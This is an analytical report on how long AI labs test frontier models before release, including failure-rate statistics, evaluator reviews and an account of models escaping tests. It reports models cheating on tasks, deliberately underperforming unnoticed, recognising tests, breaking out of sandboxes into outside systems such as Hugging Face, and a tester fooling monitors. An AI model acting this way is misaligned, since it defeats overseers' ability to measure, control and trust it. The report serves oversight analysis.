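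All these numbers are rough. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's answer of three weeks at most, unless the access was interrupted. Testers also may not have worked on every day they had access, and miclchen could include only evaluations with a published length. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't give a length, so METR's figures for OpenAI end in November 2025.

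### What evaluators tested, and what they had to leave out

METR published a day-by-day account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that shows how quickly two weeks can go:

- **November 4:** METR received an early version of the model.
- **November 7:** It received a second version.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered METR's most important questions about how it had trained the model.
- **November 11:** OpenAI said that the second version was final.
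- **November 12:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR reran the tests, so most of the published results date from after the warning. It therefore had two days to produce the main findings of its preliminary report. This was possible because its tests are largely automated. A team that relied on experts working through long exercises could not have started again so late. METR concluded that the model was a modest improvement on GPT-5, which agreed with its other evidence.

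METR also limited its evaluation to whether the model could greatly speed up AI research or survive on its own outside human control. It did not examine how the model tends to behave or whether it could help people build weapons. METR had considered sabotage inside an AI company in its work on GPT-5, but left most of that question out this time because a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer. Several of its conclusions depended on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify.

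Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in which lack of time limited what an evaluator could conclude. Apollo Research received one version on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points to a passage in the system card about how often the model recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one on February 5.

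More time would not solve every testing problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number a robust measurement. It needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, which it could not have built during one release.

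Testers' access to models and information improved in some ways over the same period. METR had tested only an earlier version of GPT-4.5, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it received the final version, a second version without the usual refusals, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents that occurred during OpenAI's own use of the model. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio also tested several versions, including the one that OpenAI called the launch candidate. A week with the final model and its reasoning may well be more useful than two weeks with an early version and no access to its reasoning.

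However, models have become harder to test. Evaluators mainly read a model's chain of thought to detect whether it recognizes that it is being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The same number of days of testing might therefore reveal less about a model in late 2026 than it did in 2024.

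### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card and published one about six weeks later. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had skipped tests for dangerous abilities.

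Google's explanation is weak because people were already using the experimental version and could be harmed by it. OpenAI's is better because a model that adds no new abilities probably adds little new danger, but readers had to take the company's word that GPT-4.1 was such a model.

A late card is poor evidence of short testing, however, because a company may be slow to write up its tests. Grok 4 had one of the most delayed cards of 2025 and, if xAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute is accurate, some of the longest outside testing. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card on August 8, 2024, twelve weeks after the launch, although outsiders had been testing the model since March. The delay still matters because users and outside researchers have no evidence to examine while the model is new.

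The cards for the main releases of 2026 were more prompt. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day it released the model. In August it also published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) on the same day as the update it covers, which was to models OpenAI had already tested. But a card published on release day may still be incomplete. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the section on the model's behaviour to say more about the limits of its tests, and later in the month it corrected some medical scores that a configuration error had distorted.

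Outside review can also arrive late. Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work is dated February 11, 2026, six days after the model's release. METR (2026) published its review of that report on March 12, when customers had been using the model for five weeks. METR found the evidence for the most part clearly presented but objected to the reasoning in several places.

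### Could shorter tests be just as good?

OpenAI's main defence is automation. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. One chip would take about 80 years to do this, but 10,000 chips could finish in three days, so the number of calendar days is a poor measure of how much of this testing took place. The company said it tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release.

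Automation helps most when software can recognise a failure. METR used a language model to look for cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts at tasks. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. METR's staff didn't have to read the other 358 attempts, but they still had to check each flagged one because about half were false alarms. Automation saves much less time in the trials where experts plan an attack with a model's help, because those trials measure the experts' own work.

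Another defence is that many releases are small updates. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about nine weeks in the summer of 2026. It judged that Sonnet 5 did not go beyond what its existing models could do, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Repeating every slow test of dangerous abilities for such models would mostly waste effort. METR has also tried to assess models in advance. In November 2025 it estimated how far OpenAI's models could improve over the next six months and concluded that the risks it had examined would stay low unless progress sped up sharply.

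This defence is stronger for abilities than for behaviour. Anthropic assessed the risk from Sonnet 5's own conduct as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the automated audit of its behaviour. A new model can behave worse than an old one without being more capable, so its behaviour needs new tests even when the company can reuse its conclusions about weapons.

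Testing can also begin before training ends, as it did with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This saves time, but the late bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that early results can't simply replace tests of the finished model.

Companies now do some testing well before a release, to prepare for using a model themselves. OpenAI tightened its rules for internal use after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls. By the time of Astra, a new model had to pass tests of its behaviour and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. METR has also moved towards this kind of testing. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a hostile Claude could run unauthorised copies of itself there. The table leaves out time spent in this way,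 so it probably understates how much testing took place in 2026.

Together, these explanations make a drop in testing time from six months to several weeks seem fairly harmless for a modest update. They are much weaker reasons for giving an outside institute three working days, or for setting a schedule that leaves an evaluator unable to reach a conclusion.

### Was competition the cause?

Most of the insiders who complained about GPT-4o and o3 thought the time for testing had shrunk. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI's leaders had set the date before the tests for catastrophic risk began. This timing is the most direct evidence of commercial pressure on a test, although companies also set launch dates early for ordinary reasons, such as booking staff and preparing publicity. For o3, City AM linked the short tests to OpenAI's race with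 Google, Meta and xAI, but the testers who spoke to the Financial Times knew much more about their deadlines than about the reasons for them.

METR's access to OpenAI's models grew between September 2024 and August 2025, while DeepSeek, Google and xAI all released strong models. If competition were the main influence on outside testers' access, that access should have shrunk as more companies caught up. But this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because an outside evaluator can work while OpenAI prepares to release a model, so giving METR an extra week may not delay the launch. Competition should put the most pressure on tests that would delay the release of a finished model.

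The releases of September 2026 are mixed evidence. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic went without the UK institute's testing when a rival was close to release, which fits the theory, but there are other possible reasons. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents, mostly running on Mythos 5, took 19 unauthorised actions during its security tests. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside security testing. It had also limited access to Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, although Ticong points out that a similar restriction did not stop the institute from testing Mythos 5.

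OpenAI, facing the same rival, had delayed Astra earlier in the year because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). It used some of the time to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI reported that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So at least one company has held back a leading model during a close race when the danger was obvious enough.

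The theory also implies that companies would cut tests for harm to outsiders before tests of whether the product works. The 2025 complaint about biological weapons fits that prediction. The 2026 documents don't fit it well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report extensive testing for biological and cyber risks. However, the companies publish too little about their product tests to show whether they cut those more or less than the safety tests.

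The most useful figure would be the time between a company's choice of a model's final version and its release, compared across launches with and without a close rival. METR's diary gives this figure for one model. OpenAI told METR on November 11, 2025 that it had settled on the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and released the model eight days later. Google had released Gemini 3 the day before that release, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 the following week. Eight days is short and the competition was intense, but without the same figure for a launch in a quieter month, there is no way to tell whether OpenAI would have waited longer with less competition.

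## How much testing is enough?

The number of days a company spent testing means little unless we also know which failures the tests could have caught in that time and how much harm those failures would do. Random failures with a fixed, low rate are a good place to start because the arithmetic is simple.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs, where a run is one conversation or one task. Each run has a 0.999 probability of going well, so testers who do 300 independent runs have a 0.999^300, or about 74%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

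Testers who see no failures in *n* runs can also work backwards to find how high the failure rate *p* could be before that result became unlikely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, the tests would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

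| Test runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A model can pass all 3,000 tests it is given and still fail a thousand times a day in use. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure. At that rate, badly formatted spreadsheets would be a nuisance, but deleted databases would cause a scandal.

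Detecting common failures takes far fewer runs. The 1,800 sandbox scenarios that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 were easily enough to show that its 3.1% rate was an improvement on Mythos 5.1's 21%. But to have even an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a failure rate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 23,500 runs of each model.

Testers can find rare failures in far fewer runs by trying to provoke them. If a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 ordinary runs occurs in 1 of 20 runs designed to provoke it, 60 of those runs have about a 95% chance of revealing it. That is a good reason to pay people to attack a model instead of only replaying ordinary conversations. But testers have to guess what will provoke a failure, and a clean result puts no upper bound on the rate of failures they did not think of.

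### Why a clean result proves less in practice

The 3/*n* rule assumes that runs are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. If the failure depends entirely on the scenario, repeating a safe one adds no information. The testers have effectively tested 30 cases, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10.

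Most tests fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle the same problem by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent ones.

A company with enough computing power can repeat its existing test scenarios a million times overnight, but it needs people and extra time to think of different ones. Language models can write scenarios too, though they may overlook the same things as the model being tested.

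Users also do things that testers don't. According to Anthropic's advice, as reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and go wrong by the fifth. A test made up of single questions can't detect this. The arrangement of multiple-choice answers can also change a score. Anthropic warned against relying on refusal rates, since a model that refused every question about suicide would score well while failing people in crisis. Repeating a badly designed test can make its results more precise, but it doesn't correct these errors.

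Failure rates are an especially poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. A jailbreak that would turn up once in ten million random prompts might work every time for the person who discovers it, and that person can post it online. A better measure is how much skill and effort an attacker needs.

Models can also recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs then carry any information, and the upper bound rises back to 1 in 100. Nobody knows the real percentage, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

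Tests can overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was for. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If that is true more generally, tests are more reliable for choosing between two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

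Someone also has to notice the failures that do occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. But the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

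Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, so a test programme of a few thousand runs would probably have contained none. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs with no detected failures is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

### What another week is worth

More testing is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the losses from waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a serious undetected flaw, and that another week of testing would have a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The extra week then has a 3% chance of finding a flaw, so it is worthwhile if catching the flaw before release would prevent more than about 33 times as much harm as the week's delay would cause in losses.

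If that week of testing reveals nothing, the chance that a flaw remains falls to about 7%. A second week is then worthwhile only if catching the flaw would prevent about 46 times as much harm as a week's delay causes, and a third only if it would prevent about 65 times as much. On these assumptions, a flaw that would do ten times as much harm as a week's delay doesn't justify even one more week of testing, while one that would do a thousand times as much harm as a week's delay justifies about ten.

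An extra week of testing makes a release more careful only if the results could change the decision to release. If executives would release the model whatever the testers found, the extra testing might still help engineers improve the safeguards.

Longer testing also makes users wait for the benefits of a new model. They usually have an older model already, so they lose only the difference between the two while they wait. For a modest update, that is probably very little. The loss is larger if the new model can do something valuable that no available model can, such as helping a laboratory with research or finding security flaws before criminals do.

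Anthropic's Mythos models illustrate both the drawbacks and the benefits of delaying a release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to a critic. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought that restricting them to a few partners until then had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead. But the delay let many companies secure their systems before such capable models became widely available. It would have had this benefit even if further tests had found nothing.

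Caution also has drawbacks after a model is released. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block a significant number of legitimate requests, enough that biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise their own looser rules. He was defending his company's record, so his account of its sacrifices deserves some scepticism. thezvi accepted that the sacrifices hurt Anthropic but thought that other considerations had forced its decisions in several cases.

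As in the two-firm example, a company bears only part of the harm its product causes, which biases it towards releasing early. It also ignores most of what its users lose by waiting, which creates some bias towards releasing late. These two biases may roughly cancel out for an ordinary product flaw, but probably not for one that could kill people who have never used the product.

### Deadlines and drug safety

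Research on drug approvals offers some evidence about whether reviewers make worse decisions as a deadline approaches. A 1992 US law led to target dates for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide whether companies may sell new drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or within 6 months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

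In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and his colleagues studied when the FDA approved new drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that between 1993 and 2004, the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. This pattern did not appear in the four decades before the law. Drugs that the agency approved in those two months also had more safety problems later.

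Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the link between deadlines and safety and found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted the mistakes but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, show that the FDA approved 88 drugs close to its deadlines between 1993 and 2005. Those drugs had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, such as one that led to a "black box" warning, the most serious on an American drug label. Carpenter maintained that his conclusions were still accurate.

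That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result noticeably. It might also be that difficult applications take until the deadline to resolve and the same drugs cause more trouble later, even if nobody hurried. The study is suggestive but not conclusive.

The comparison is still useful because it separates a short review from a hurried one. Nineteen months is far longer than any AI model is tested before release, yet reviewers may still have rushed at the end. Similarly, three weeks of testing with no fixed launch date might be safer than six weeks that end on the day of a press event. GPT-4o, whose launch date was set in advance, is a worrying case for this reason. A similar study of AI would count the problems that appeared after release and compare models that finished testing just before a fixed launch date with those that finished well ahead, but companies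 publish too few dates for anyone to do this well.

The pressure is probably stronger in AI, because an AI company decides when its own product is safe enough to sell, while the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves.

### Learning from use

If testing can't find every rare failure, a company could release the model to a few people and watch what happens. Suppose the company first gives the model that fails in 1 of 1,000 runs to 1% of its users, who produce 10,000 runs a day. They would see about 10 failures on the first day, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none. A full release would have caused about 1,000 failures that day. The small release also avoids some of the weaknesses of testing, because real users bring real tasks and there is no test for the model to detect.

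Outside reviewers rely on evidence from a model's use after release. METR (2026) was more confident that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low because customers had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The argument is much weaker for very rare failures. If a model fails in 1 of 10 million runs, the 1% release will go about 1,000 days on average before its first failure, while the full release will fail about once every ten days. The small release therefore ends without a failure, and the public discovers the problem after the full release. The company can restore a deleted file and apologise, but a later fix does not help if the model has given someone a workable plan for a biological weapon.

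Some releases are hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back what the model has already told people. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't withdraw the model at all. A period without incidents is also weak evidence against failures that are hard to see, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research.

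Another objection is that a model may cause harm during testing, before its release. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened during security evaluations built by a single partner. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in the month before its release. More tests of that kind would have created more opportunities for an accident. Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, according to Ryan, and it now monitors web-search tests in real time.

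For this reason, METR now thinks that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at its public release. For example, METR (2026) reports that its researcher inside Anthropic, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Still, a test of a model in the week before its launch would have missed this weakness in the company's monitoring.

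Iterative deployment therefore makes sense for failures that are fairly common, easy to see and reversible. It is a poor way to learn about catastrophic misuse or sabotage. For those risks, a company needs strong evidence before anyone uses the model, including its own staff.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The hardest problem for testing, however extensive, is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 discusses misalignment at length and raises the company's estimate of the risk from it in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

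Anthropic did not base that judgment on a failure rate. It made a chain of claims about its models, which run roughly as follows:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
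- If misalignment appears only in certain situations, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic was less confident about the safeguards if a model turned out to be severely misaligned throughout, and thought they were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. It also listed ways the whole argument could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

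METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well.

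They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a company's methods produce the answer "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The answer "low" then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 16%. Running the same tests for another month would not help much, because the weakness is in the method.

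METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the model can't cause a catastrophe, will also get weaker as models become more capable. Eventually, Anthropic will have to show that a model wouldn't cause one even though it could, or that safeguards would stop it. METR's review suggests that Anthropic was not close to showing either in August 2026.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

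METR also had a great deal of other internal data when it later reviewed the same report's section on automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. In both cases, the outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but had reservations about the assessment behind it.

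Some of this would be true of any company, because the science is so young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. When a model scores well on a test of its behaviour, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is well behaved or has learned in training to do well on that sort of test. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence, since nobody can develop standards from private judgments. On that view, it is premature to ask an auditor to certify that a company has tested enough.

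### Grading the companies

Some organisations rate companies' safety practices as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave these grades in its summer edition, published in July:

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
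| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table omits current harms, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most severe failures. The reviewers worked mostly from public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey by the institute. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey.

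The risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring testing. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in that area because the company ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. Even so, the top three companies all received a C+.

Small differences in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI had a C+ in the winter edition, and its summer score was 0.02 short of another C+. The gap between the top three and the bottom three companies is far too large to dismiss, although some of it may reflect how much each company publishes. A company that tested thoroughly but kept the results private would get a poor grade because the reviewers could not know about the testing.

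The index also grades companies, and a careful company can still release a bad model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Reviewers also can't see much of what happens inside a company. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest a few months after the company came first for risk assessment.

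A reviewer can't judge from a letter grade alone whether a company tested a particular model enough. The most useful additional details would be how many distinct scenarios the testers used, how often the model appeared to recognise them as tests, and how many deliberately planted failures the company's monitors caught.

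## What happens when employees warn that testing is being rushed?

The people who run a company's tests can see weaknesses in them long before an outside reviewer could. In 2026, two OpenAI employees reported such a weakness to the company's executives, who replied that the tests had to move fast to meet the release schedule. A serious failure followed a few months later. Haste may have caused it, but the evidence for that is less complete than the order of events suggests.

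### The warning and the reply

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their capabilities. Executives replied that the tests needed to proceed as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI took no extra precautions. The New York Times revealed the exchange in late September, in a story Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

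In July, models escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

DT Next carried a longer version of the story, in which two employees said staff had been raising concerns about the testing for months. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used for day-to-day safety. The employees said the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly.

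Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety problems, but recognised that it needed to move faster. He did not deny the exchange in his published remarks. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members of Congress complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of an earlier reply to them, dated August 31.

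### What OpenAI overlooked

OpenAI published its own account of the incident on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI on the same day give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed models using the internet and exchanging messages when they were not supposed to.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
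- **July 5:** The models' activity had knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know the significance of what other staff had already seen.
- **July 7:** OpenAI restarted the tests after closing some of the security holes.
- **July 11 to 13:** The models broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19 and 20:** Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible.

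OpenAI didn't suspect its own involvement even after Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

This was partly a communication failure, because the team that saw the signs in May did not get the news to the people who later had to act on it. Better reporting lines might have solved that, but they would not have helped on June 27, when the responders already knew that a test was behaving strangely and let it continue. OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. OpenAI wrote in the shorter one that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in the technical report that they "could have".

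The monitoring failure is closer to what the two employees had warned about. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for those tests, as testers often do so that refusals don't hide a model's abilities. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, because it doesn't interfere with what the model does.

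OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In October it reported that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. These figures are encouraging but probably flattering, because they describe the monitoring OpenAI had after the incident, and the company had tuned a monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour involved while reviewing its old records. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse. An early alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test in response to the June alert.

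### Who can now stop a test

OpenAI responded with new rules for monitoring and for getting concerns to someone with the authority to act. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during a test or during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

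When the monitors detect something worrying, the system is supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to shut down a test automatically if nobody answers.

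Under those time limits, staff in the July case would have paused the test about a day before the break-in, even if they had taken the full 30 minutes after being alerted.

The more important change is that a severe alert now stops the test unless the responders can show that nothing is wrong. On June 27, the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. They could not have shown that nothing was wrong, because the activity they had found was real. But the new rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, and in August the company was still working out which kinds of behaviour counted as severe.

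OpenAI also promised a protocol that would name the teams that must respond when a model misbehaves and specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The protocol is meant to cover problems that employees notice as well as those that software detects. It would help a team like the one that saw the signs in May. It would help less when someone objects to a test before anything has gone wrong, as the two employees did. They complained that monitoring was missing, so they had no alert to escalate.

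The new monitoring requirement addresses that complaint for the most capable models, since managers can no longer skip monitoring to save time. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it. The new safeguards also had an early setback in September, when the company disclosed that its latest model had broken through them to reach the internet, and that a review had found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

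Warnings seem to have carried more weight by then. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its own researchers had raised security concerns. But this followed a public scandal, which would have made ignoring another warning much harder to defend.

### Did the release schedule cause the break-in?

OpenAI says the main model involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. If so, no launch depended on that model's test results, which makes it harder to blame the break-in on pressure to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but in a smaller role.

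The schedule could still have mattered indirectly. The prototype went through the same tests as GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same kind of environment. If executives chose to skip monitoring there to get commercial models ready on time, the prototype would have gone unmonitored too. This is plausible, but no published evidence establishes it.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had not got round to extending its monitoring. According to the technical report, the company had concentrated on monitoring how its staff used coding agents rather than on research. A company might extend its monitoring slowly because it underestimates the danger, whether or not it has a launch date to meet. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. All four companies are competing to release models,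 so competition might be the common cause, but models might also have learned to hack faster than any of these companies expected.

OpenAI was also slow to respond to some warnings that were not obviously connected to a launch. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told the company that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, a non-profit called the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. OpenAI neglected the report until one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. These cases suggest that OpenAI handled unwelcome security news badly in general, and the release schedule was only one of the reasons.

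Hindsight also makes the executives look worse. Suppose they receive 100 safety warnings a year, and two concern problems that later cause a serious incident. After an incident, reporters will look for the warning that turned out to be right, and they may well find it. They are much less likely to write about the other 98, some of which the executives may have had good reasons to set aside.

That defence is unconvincing because the warning was fairly specific and OpenAI already had suitable software running elsewhere in the company. Extending it to these tests would have taken computing power and people to deal with the alerts, and it might have slowed the work. But this was a modest precaution compared with halting some of its training for weeks, as the company later had to do.

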